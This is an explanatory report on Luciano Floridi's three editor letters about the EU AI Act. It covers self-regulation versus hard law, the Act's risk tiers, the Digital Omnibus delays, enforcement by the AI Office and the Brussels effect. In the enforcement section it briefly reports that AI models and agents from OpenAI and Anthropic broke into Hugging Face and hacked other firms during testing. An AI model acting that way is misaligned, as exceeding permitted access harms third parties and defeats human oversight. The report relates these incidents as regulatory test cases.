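# Luciano Floridi on the EU AI Act: three papers on hard law, risk and the legal definition of AI

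## What are the three papers, and what law were they written about?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It places duties on companies and public bodies that build or use AI systems, with stricter duties for riskier systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. During the negotiations, the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi published three short pieces on the legal regulation of AI in *Philosophy & Technology*, an academic journal he edits. He argued that the philosophy behind the Commission's draft was sound despite some flaws, that the digital industry had failed to regulate itself and needed binding law, and that the EU and the US had come close to agreeing on a legal definition of AI.

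### Three editor letters

Floridi's *The European Legislation on AI* is an eight-page paper on the European Commission's draft of the law (the Proposal). It went online on 3 June 2021, about six weeks after the Commission published the draft. Floridi discussed the thinking behind the Proposal, including where the law should apply, which values it should protect and what kind of thing it should take AI to be. He did not summarise the Proposal, since many short summaries already existed. He also set aside two weaknesses that other readers had spotted, the definition of AI and the list of banned uses.

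Floridi's *The End of an Era*, a four-page paper published online on 10 November 2021, has a wider subject. He looks back over the digital industry since about 2004 and asks whether companies can police their own ethics. He concludes that they had the chance to do so and missed it. He mentions the AI Act briefly, as one of several EU laws he expected to replace self-regulation.

Two years later, Floridi returned to the definition of AI, which he had set aside. In *On the Brussels-Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he compared the EU's drafts with Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023, to see whether the two governments meant the same thing by the term. He declined to compare the two texts in full. The nine-page letter went online on 27 December 2023.

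All three papers are labelled "editor letter", which affects how much weight to give them. *Philosophy & Technology* sends research articles to double-blind review, in which author and reviewer do not know each other's names, and the process takes three months on average. The editor-in-chief does not publish research articles there. Both 2021 letters were accepted on the day they were received, so they cannot have gone through such a review, though Floridi thanks colleagues for comments on earlier versions of each.

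The letters are best read as essays by a well-placed participant. Floridi argues from legal texts, examples and, in the November 2021 letter, his memory of meetings in Brussels. He gathered no data and tested no hypothesis. The statistics in the 2023 letter, such as the rise in AI-related laws passed across 127 countries from 1 in 2016 to 37 in 2022, come from the *AI Index Report 2023*.

### Floridi's part in preparing the law

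Floridi worked at the Oxford Internet Institute when he wrote the 2021 letters. By the 2023 letter, he had moved to Yale University, where he is founding director of the Digital Ethics Center, and he also held a post at the University of Bologna. He still held both positions in 2026, when ISSNAF, an association of Italian scholars in North America, interviewed him for *Luciano Floridi*.

His seat on a European Commission expert group is more important for the letters. In *Professor Luciano Floridi appointed to the EU Commission High-Level Expert Group* (2018), Exeter College announced that the Commission had chosen Floridi, a fellow of the college, as one of 52 experts from universities, civil society and industry who would advise on AI policy. The group's main product was the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which the European Audiovisual Observatory's publication notice dates to 8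 April 2019. Under the guidelines' seven principles, an AI system should stay under human oversight, work reliably and safely, protect privacy and handle data with care, and be open about how it operates. It should also treat people fairly, benefit society and the environment, and leave someone answerable for its results.

The Commission did not set up the group to prepare a law. According to the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, nobody envisaged a new regulation in 2018. The Commission changed course because the experts pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society organisations demanded mandatory rules, and some companies wanted legal certainty. Under Recital 7 of the finished Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems should take the group's guidelines into account. (Recitals are the explanatory passages at the front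 of an EU law, which help courts interpret it but do not bind anyone.) Recital 27 restates the seven principles and notes that they are non-binding.

In November 2021 Floridi wrote that the group had "provided the ethical framework for the AI Act", and he made much the same point to ISSNAF in 2026. He was therefore judging a law he had helped to prepare. His role was limited, since he was one of 52 members and the Commission's staff drafted the articles. He mentions his membership in both 2021 letters, but it still gave him a reason to think well of the result. For example, he recalls pressing the group to strike passages on "artificial consciousness" from the first draft of its guidelines, and in the same letter he praises the Proposal for leaving out such speculation.

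Floridi also disclosed, in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* (2019), that some of his research had received grants from Google Europe, which had its own seat on the expert group, and from British and EU public funders. There is little sign in the November 2021 letter that the Google money made him gentle with technology companies.

### Hard law, soft law and self-regulation

That letter's argument depends on the distinction between hard law and soft law. Hard law is legally binding and backed by penalties. The AI Act is hard law, and Smuha notes that a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Floridi defines soft law as "rules without direct binding effect". His example is the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, which issues recommendations to states and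 cannot punish those that ignore them. This usage is standard among lawyers. Burri, in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the conventional view in international law that soft norms only offer guidance.

Self-regulation is a narrower idea than soft law, which can come from a public body. In self-regulation, an industry writes its own rules and monitors its own compliance with them, without outside control.

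The AI Act, for example, obliges a company that supplies software for ranking job applicants to provide for human oversight. That obligation is hard law. The 2019 guidelines contain the same principle but attach no penalty, so they work as soft law. If the makers of recruitment software agreed among themselves that a person would look at every rejection, and then checked their own compliance, that would be self-regulation.

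### Hard ethics and soft ethics

Floridi also distinguishes between hard and soft ethics. This is easy to confuse with the distinction between hard and soft law, because the two use the same words for different ideas. *Soft Ethics* (2018) defines hard ethics as the moral reasoning that goes into making new law or challenging existing law. A duty of this kind can hold even where the law forbids the act. Floridi calls this the Rosa Parks Principle, after the Black American woman who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger when the law required it.

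Soft ethics concerns what a person or company ought to do beyond the law, once they have complied with it. It never calls for breaking the law. Floridi calls this the Matthew Principle, after the Gospel passage about rendering to Caesar what is Caesar's. Both kinds of ethics assume that the act in question is possible, since nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.

Floridi uses pay as the example in his November 2021 letter. An employer who pays staff the legal minimum has complied with the law. Whether the employer should pay more is a matter of soft ethics. An argument that the minimum is unjust and that parliament should raise it would belong to hard ethics.

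Soft ethics applies only where the law is already morally acceptable. In 2018 Floridi thought the EU met this condition for digital matters and that China, North Korea and Russia did not. He thought the United States also needed hard ethics on net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike). Because of this condition, two people who disagree about whether a minimum wage is fair will also disagree about whether a call for higher pay is hard or soft ethics. The distinction can help them see where they disagree, but it cannot settle the dispute.

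Floridi distinguishes hard ethics, which comes before a law and shapes its text, from soft ethics, which comes after it and helps people interpret the text and do more than it demands. He worked this out for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Applied to the AI Act, the distinction gives the expert group's 2019 guidelines both roles, since they fed into the drafting and remain as non-binding advice beside the finished rules. It also explains why Floridi could declare the era of self-regulation over in November 2021 and still support soft ethics, since he wanted companies to do more than the law required once there was one.

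### A regulation with four levels of risk

The AI Act is a regulation, one of the two main forms of EU legislation. A regulation applies directly, with the same text and binding force in all 27 member states. The other form, a directive, sets goals that every state must achieve and leaves each to write its own national law. The GDPR, also a regulation, replaced a 1995 privacy directive. As Floridi explains, people and companies can rely on a regulation before their national courts wherever it gives them rights in clear, precise and unconditional terms.

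The EU chose a regulation for commercial as well as ethical reasons. Smuha reports that the EU feared differing national AI rules would split its single market. Member states may not add their own restrictions on AI unless the Act expressly allows it, but they keep much of the enforcement through national supervisory authorities.

Smuha describes the Act as essentially product safety law. An AI system must meet set requirements before it goes on sale, much as a toy or a medical device must under older EU laws. How strict the requirements are depends on the level of risk, which is what "risk-based approach" means. The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) gives examples for each of the four levels.

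| Level of risk | Example | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring of people by governments or companies | The Act bans it |
| High | Software used in recruitment | Strict requirements, among them risk mitigation, high-quality data and human oversight |
| Transparency | Chatbots | Users must learn that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | Spam filters | Nothing, though companies may adopt voluntary codes of conduct |

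Most AI systems fall in the bottom row. Some high-risk systems are parts of products that safety law already covers, such as cars and medical devices. The rest are standalone systems that mainly threaten people's rights, such as tools that screen job candidates or detect cheating in exams.

The risk level depends more on how a system is used than on the technique inside it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in workplaces and schools among the banned practices, and it also lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses. The page has nine bans, one more than in 2024, because of a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules that were not in the Proposal.

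### From the 2019 guidelines to the law in force

The political push came from Ursula von der Leyen, who pledged on 16 July 2019 to propose AI legislation within 100 days of her election as Commission President. Floridi thought the strategy was reasonable but the timetable unrealistic, and guessed that the work would need at least a year. The proposal took twenty-one months, during which the COVID-19 pandemic began.

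The Proposal then went to the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, and to the directly elected European Parliament. Each adopted its own version before the two negotiated a common text with the Commission's help. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Sources Online, 2024) records the official steps from the Proposal to publication. Floridi's letters fall among these steps as follows.

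| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2019 | The expert group publishes its ethics guidelines |
| 19 February 2020 | The Commission publishes a White Paper outlining a risk-based approach |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes the Proposal |
| 3 June 2021 | *The European Legislation on AI* appears |
| 10 November 2021 | *The End of an Era* appears |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
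| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position |
| 4 December 2023 | The journal accepts Floridi's letter on the legal definition of AI |
| 9 December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach an informal deal |
| 27 December 2023 | The letter on the legal definition appears |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament approves the deal |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 13 June 2024 | Council and Parliament sign the Act |
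| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

The Act's duties were to apply in stages after it entered into force. Smuha gives the original schedule: six months for the bans, a year for general-purpose AI models, two years for most other provisions, and three for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

When Floridi wrote the two letters of 2021, the Proposal was the only version of the Act, so any clause he criticises in them comes from a first draft that the Council and the Parliament had not yet amended. For the 2023 letter he could compare three versions, the Commission's, the Council's and the Parliament's. The journal accepted that letter five days before the negotiators reached a deal and published it eighteen days after the deal, so his hope for a good final agreement appeared in print when there already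 was one. None of the three letters deals with the wording that became law.

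## Why did Floridi conclude that self-regulation had failed, and has hard law replaced it?

Floridi often argued for self-regulation in the past, as a first step that other steps, including legislation, should follow. In his November 2021 letter, he recalls meetings in Brussels after 2004 at which managers, politicians and civil servants commonly supported it, for example as a way of handling free speech online. "It was not a bad idea," he writes, and he explains that he chose the double negative to give the idea limited praise.

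### Why self-regulation seemed worth trying

Self-regulation was attractive mainly because companies could improve their conduct without waiting for parliaments or international agreements, which matters in an industry that changes as fast as the digital one. Floridi also thought that companies with good rules of their own would avoid some disasters and find later laws easier to obey, and that lawmakers could see which voluntary rules worked before writing binding ones. His model was the Italian industrialist Adriano Olivetti, who in Floridi's view ran his company on soft ethics (doing more than a decent law requires) and prospered.

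Floridi had reservations even then. Facebook wanted to keep children under 13 off its platform through a code of conduct rather than legislation. He objected that giving parents more control should not make them legally responsible in the company's place. If a child buys alcohol in an English shop, the parents may get a reprimand, but the shop is in legal trouble.

### The cases and the diagnosis

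Floridi says self-regulation came of age in 2014. The EU's highest court had just recognised a "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove certain results about them, and Google set up an Advisory Council to work out how to respond. Floridi sat on the council and thinks it had some success.

What followed disappointed him. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent, a scandal that Floridi calls predictable and preventable. In 2019 Google appointed an outside council on AI ethics, again with Floridi as a member, and soon scrapped it. The industry responded to worries about AI with hundreds of codes, guidelines and manifestos. Many people suspected "blue washing", Floridi's term for making a company look more digitally ethical than it is. By the time Facebook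 created its Oversight Board in 2020 to review its content decisions, he thought the time for such bodies had passed.

Floridi attributes these failures to companies that seemed "reluctant or unable" to change at the level of top management, where bad habits were too deeply rooted. He does not blame a shortage of money or staff. He concluded that law should replace self-regulation as soon as possible. He quotes the Gospel parable of the banquet, in which the invited guests stay away and the host orders his servant to compel people to come in.

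Floridi's conclusion is narrower than the letter's title suggests. A month later he condensed the argument for the trade association techUK in *From self-regulation to legal compliance* (2021), where he declared self-regulation over "as a default and main option". He still saw a role for soft ethics, including where the law is missing or unclear. He also credited the period of self-regulation with some useful work, such as clearer analysis of the problems and greater public awareness of them.

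### What the cases can prove

Floridi chose these cases to illustrate a view he already held. He does not say how many self-regulatory schemes existed, how many failed or what would have counted as success, and by his own account the first one partly worked. The two Google councils could only give advice, so they are weak evidence about industry codes with proper monitoring. Cambridge Analytica is an awkward example for a supporter of hard law, since the EU's binding privacy rules, in place since 1995, did not prevent the scandal. Floridi sat on the councils, so he is a useful witness to how Google handled outside advice, but Google is only one company.

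The phrase "reluctant or unable" also covers several explanations, which call for different remedies. If managers could behave better but prefer not to, fines give them a reason to change. If each company fears losing business to less scrupulous rivals, a law that binds them all removes that fear. But sometimes nobody yet knows how to do what a code requires, such as reliably testing a system for bias, and a legal duty does not supply that knowledge. The EU ran into this problem when it tried to apply the AI Act.

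Even if self-regulation failed as badly as Floridi thinks, law may not do better, because regulators can lack staff, expertise or political support.

### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the measurement that Floridi's letter lacks. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight promises from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in 2024. The promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House created no system for checking compliance, and companies faced no penalty for breaking their promises.

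The researchers turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed in 75.6 percent of the 480 cases and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced AI, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

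These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so, perhaps for security reasons, gets a zero. Some high scores also mean little. Half of the companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either.

The results partly support Floridi, since companies kept their promises unevenly when nobody checked. They fit less well with the "embarrassing vacuity" he saw in the AI ethics codes, because the companies building the most powerful systems could document most of what they had promised. The study cannot show whether a law would have achieved more, and Wang and colleagues note that there is little evidence comparing voluntary with mandatory rules for AI.

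### The case for keeping industry involved

The best case for voluntary rules rests on their speed and flexibility, not on companies' good intentions. The White House had its first promises from companies in July 2023, while the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary rules let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble, and follow one approach across countries with different laws. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report Hodes's prediction that today's voluntary commitments will turn into shared tests, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation.

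Co-regulation is meant to keep these advantages and add a check. The legislature sets a binding duty, industry helps work out the details, and a public authority enforces the result. The EU took roughly this path for general-purpose AI models. Its code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to comply, but *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) points out that the code does not replace the regulation. A company that refuses to sign still has the legal duties. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) defends the code as valuable for global governance at a time when many countries are moving away from hard regulation.

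Floridi could accept this arrangement, since he always wanted voluntary rules to complement legislation. But his subtitle's phrase "from self-regulation to hard law" is too simple a description of what happened, because the EU built its hard law for the most powerful models partly out of a voluntary code.

### How European law was meant to reach foreign companies

Most of the largest AI developers are outside Europe, so Floridi's remedy would achieve little if the law covered only companies based there. In the June 2021 letter, he calls the Proposal "aterritorial" instead of "extraterritorial", the term lawyers would normally use, because he wanted a word for law in which territory no longer matters much. For example, if a bank uses AI to manage loans and the system affects people in Europe, the law applies no matter where the bank or its software supplier is based.

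Floridi expected foreign companies to comply because the EU, with 450 million people and about a sixth of the world economy, is a hard market to abandon. The Proposal also included fines ranging from €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover to €30 million or 6 percent, and the final Act raised the maximum.

He then predicted a "Brussels effect", a term he takes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Companies often find one worldwide standard more practical than several, so they follow EU rules even where those rules do not bind them. Floridi added that a company with high standards in Europe would struggle to justify lower ones elsewhere. He also expected some governments to borrow from the AI Act. He thought China might adapt parts of it, and that the US federal government would probably prefer antitrust law but individual states might follow the EU, as California had done on privacy.

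In the same letter, Floridi warned that strict rules might push risky research out of the EU, into countries with weak laws or weak enforcement. The EU could then import the finished products and check only whether they comply now, not how they were made. His example is a medical device whose makers trained it abroad on personal data in ways that EU law forbids. He wanted the EU to examine a product's history as well as its current compliance, and he thought the Proposal already went some way towards this.

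The part of the warning about imports describes Europe's position well. Schwab and colleagues count the EU among the jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, so the most advanced AI used in Europe comes mostly from abroad. This does not show that regulation drove developers away, since the leading American companies were never European.

### The Brussels effect in 2025 and 2026

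The most striking figure in favour of the Brussels effect comes from Thomson Reuters Foundation data on 2,973 companies worldwide. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47 percent of the companies citing the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. But only 13 percent of the companies in the sample have a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those cite the Act, so the 47 percent amounts to roughly 100 companies, or about 3 percent of the sample. Some of them sell in the EU and may be preparing to obey a law that binds them, which is ordinary compliance. Citing the Act also doesn't show that a company follows it.

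Whether companies will apply EU rules worldwide depends largely on how much it costs to maintain a second standard. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. Christoph argues that companies had to rebuild their systems to satisfy the GDPR and then had no reason to keep a weaker version, whereas an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a separate model for each market would cost too much. If both are right, the rules' worldwide effect will be real for a few developers of very large models and weak for almost everyone else. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by changing only their European services.

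Governments have copied the AI Act less than Floridi hoped. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found that Canada and Brazil were the only major economies moving close to the EU's model, and neither had finished its law. South Korea and Japan avoided the Act's stricter requirements, according to *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI were in binding law. No jurisdiction in the study other than the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

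Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, considered it too early to measure the Act's influence and asked instead how much influence to expect. He doubted that the EU would set the world's standard, because the risks of AI are so uncertain and the Act leaves so much open. He thought it more likely that the EU and governments elsewhere would try different rules and learn from one another. The evidence so far fits this prediction better than the "vast Brussels effect" that Floridi forecast in November 2021.

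### Which rules apply, and when

The EU has also delayed much of its law. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
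| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for standalone high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
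| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

The legislators' stated reason is that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that only eight member states had named their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Politics also played a part. Casey and Colonna (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus on AI, Legislative Legitimacy*, link the amendment to worries about growth and competitiveness, and argue that it puts political and practical aims ahead of legal and cultural ones.

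The delay could also keep some systems outside the high-risk duties after those duties begin. A high-risk system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for as long as it leaves the design largely unchanged. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the Omnibus gives companies 16 more months to use it.

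Until then, recruitment software is subject to older laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination. Its makers and users otherwise still regulate themselves, five years after Floridi declared the era of self-regulation over, and they often do little. Thomson Reuters reports that 72 percent of the companies in the Foundation's data carry out no AI impact assessments, and Hajdari puts the share that require a person to review individual AI decisions at 12.4 percent.

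The legislators postponed the high-risk duties but did not repeal them, and Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Act's structure and risk-based approach survived. Critics saw the delay as a retreat. While the Omnibus was still a proposal, Gstrein wrote in *The EU AI Act* that it undermined the EU's standing as a champion of democratic technology regulation.

### The first attempts at enforcement

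Floridi's thesis looks stronger for general-purpose AI models, because the Commission's AI Office has powers over them that no voluntary code gives anyone. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models and order changes. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

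It is unclear how well the office can use them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The regulator relied on a company's decision to publish this. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

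The aftermath is also testing Floridi's idea of aterritorial law. Euronews first reported the story in October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. If it does not, a developer could cause harm while testing a model abroad and still sell the finished model in Europe, which is close to the gap Floridi warned about in 2021.

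### The United States as a test

Floridi was partly right about the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *AI Trends for 2026* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Morrison Foerster, presents California's transparency requirements as a return of the Brussels effect. But Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who found that SB 53's central categories, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the EU regime. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois went further with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first state law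 to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

At federal level the rules are formally voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but it said that it did not require licensing. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argued in October 2026 that the result is a licensing system in practice. Companies therefore face compulsion, as Floridi thought they should, but without the published duties and known penalties that he expected hard law to bring.

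## What did Floridi praise and fault in the AI Act's design, and what did the final law change?

In his June 2021 letter, Floridi calls the philosophy behind the Proposal "commendable, despite some limitations". He likes its basis in human dignity and fundamental rights, which it shares with the GDPR, but finds it more top-down than the GDPR and less focused on protecting citizens. He also finds the risk-based approach convincing. He criticises the Proposal's concepts. The final Act differs from the Proposal on most of the points he raised, but seldom in the way he suggested.

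### Why the risk-based approach appealed to him

One of Floridi's two reasons for liking the approach is that EU laws for the internal market, the area where goods and services move freely between member states, commonly work this way.

His other reason is that the approach fits the view that "ethics benefits the market, not vice versa". He doesn't explain this further, but he mentions public trust and the wider adoption of AI in the same passage, so he presumably means that people will buy and use more AI if they have grounds to trust it. He offers no evidence for this empirical claim.

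In *Some Ethical Reflections on the EU AI Act*, Anderson concludes that the same Proposal put the market first. He points out that the Commission named the "proper functioning of the internal market" as its primary objective. In his view, the wish for legal certainty drove the drafting and made ethics secondary.

The quotation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. According to the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices*, most of the Act's bans are based on the EU's power over the internal market, and only three, all concerning policing, are based on its power over data protection. The Commission therefore had to state a market objective whatever its motives were.

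### Two meanings of "high-risk"

Floridi's most original criticism is that the Proposal used "high-risk" for two different dangers. One is that a system people want, such as autonomous driving, will fail when lives depend on it. Floridi calls this kind of system a "good thing" that should not fail. The other danger is that someone will use a system unethically, for example if police cameras matched the faces of everyone in a square against a database using real-time biometric identification. He calls this surveillance a "bad thing" that nobody should put into operation.

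The two dangers need different remedies. A driving system needs resilience, which engineers can provide through testing, backup sensors and safe ways to stop. Surveillance calls for resistance, through measures such as bans, limits on who may use it, and courts that can refuse permission. Making a surveillance system more resilient may increase the danger, since cameras that can recognise faces in the dark are better at tracking protesters.

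Floridi warned that confusing the two would make conformity assessment less feasible. In this assessment, the provider or an independent body checks that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Floridi doesn't explain why confusing them would have this effect, but examples show the problem. An assessor can measure how often a driving system misses a pedestrian and compare the result with a limit, but can't test whether the police should scan a crowd, because that depends on who is scanning, for what purpose and under whose control. If a face recognition system passed every accuracy test, buyers might mistake its certificate for approval of the surveillance.

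His example is slightly unfortunate. The Proposal already banned this kind of surveillance, as he notes, so it had put the worst uses in a separate category. Police matching of faces in recorded footage would have made his point better, since the Proposal allowed it as a high-risk use.

### The driving system under the final Act

Article 5 of the final Act does not ban autonomous driving, so its status depends on Article 6. Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

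The Digital Omnibus on AI currently defines a safety component to include any component that endangers people or property if it fails or malfunctions, which is very close to Floridi's idea of risk from failure. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not fulfil a safety function. A driving system clearly meets the definition. Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector* explains that an outside authority must also approve the vehicle, checking it against safety and environmental rules before it goes on sale.

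The driving system is therefore high-risk, but few of the Act's duties apply to it directly. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections, and the vehicle regulations are in Section B. The Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight do not apply directly to products covered by Section B. The EU is supposed to write corresponding requirements into vehicle law instead. The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B, so AI safety components in factory machines will be regulated in the same way.

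ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a blog post by a civil society organisation, criticises the move because it weakens the idea of one set of rules for all sectors and because existing machinery law may not be enough. Still, leaving vehicles to vehicle regulators has some merit, because they have long experience of testing whether cars are safe.

### Face recognition under the final Act

Article 5 bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

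Suppose the police want to find an abducted child in a railway station. Their country must first have a law that permits this use. They must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and get permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start at once and request permission within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

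These rules provide the resistance that Floridi wanted, but they apply only to use, so a company may still build and sell the technology. According to Council of the EU slides on the Proposal, the bans on harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring also covered putting such systems on the market, but the ban on real-time identification did not.

Remote biometric identification systems are high-risk where the law allows them. The European Commission lists them alongside safety components of critical infrastructure "the failure of which could put the life and health of citizens at risk". The final law therefore only partly separates Floridi's two senses of risk. Article 5 covers the worst risks from use, and Article 6(1) mainly covers risks from failure. But Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes both kinds, and providers of all the systems on it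 must meet the same requirements.

One argument for keeping them together is that many systems carry both risks. A face recognition system that works badly may lead the police to stop the wrong person, and a driving system that works perfectly may still record everywhere its passengers go. Floridi's distinction is more useful as two questions to ask about every system than as a way of sorting systems into two groups. Article 9 comes close to this by requiring providers to consider the risks of both a system's intended use and its foreseeable misuse.

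### Where high risk begins

Floridi also found the boundary of the high-risk category unclear and feared loopholes. The final Act added an exemption that arguably makes this problem worse. Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it does not profile people and poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Recruitment software that only converts CVs into a standard format might qualify.

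The provider decides whether the exemption applies, documents its reasoning and registers the system. ECNL calls this possibly the biggest loophole in the Act. The Commission wanted to use the Omnibus to abolish the registration duty. Parliament and Council kept it, but ECNL says the public entry will no longer include the provider's justification or the countries where the system is in use.

Article 6 also required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but in May it was still consulting on the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

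### Redress for people whom AI harms

Floridi expected the most improvement on redress. He thought the Proposal did too little to help people recover from harm. He recalled that AI4People, an earlier AI ethics project he had joined, had recommended a mechanism to "remedy or compensate for a wrong".

The final Act added two rights. Under Article 85, anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them if the decision-maker used the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. If a bank refuses a loan on the basis of a credit-scoring system, for example, the applicant can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right to an explanation doesn't cover critical infrastructure systems.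 AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, adds that this right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one.

Neither right compensates the applicant. According to the Act's Recital 170, EU and national law "already provide effective remedies", but a victim may struggle to prove how an opaque system caused a loss. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. However, it provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help the loan applicant.

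It has become easier to complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a new online form for these complaints. Complainants must identify themselves, but whistleblowers have a separate anonymous channel. Floridi's criticism still largely holds, because the Act gives people ways to report harm and question decisions but no compensation.

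### Manipulation, data and "human-centric" AI

The Proposal banned AI intended to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Floridi supported the aim but thought the wording so vague that a strict regulator could ban harmless systems. The final Article 5 sets more conditions for this ban. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An online shop that nudges customers towards more expensive shoes would probably not be banned.

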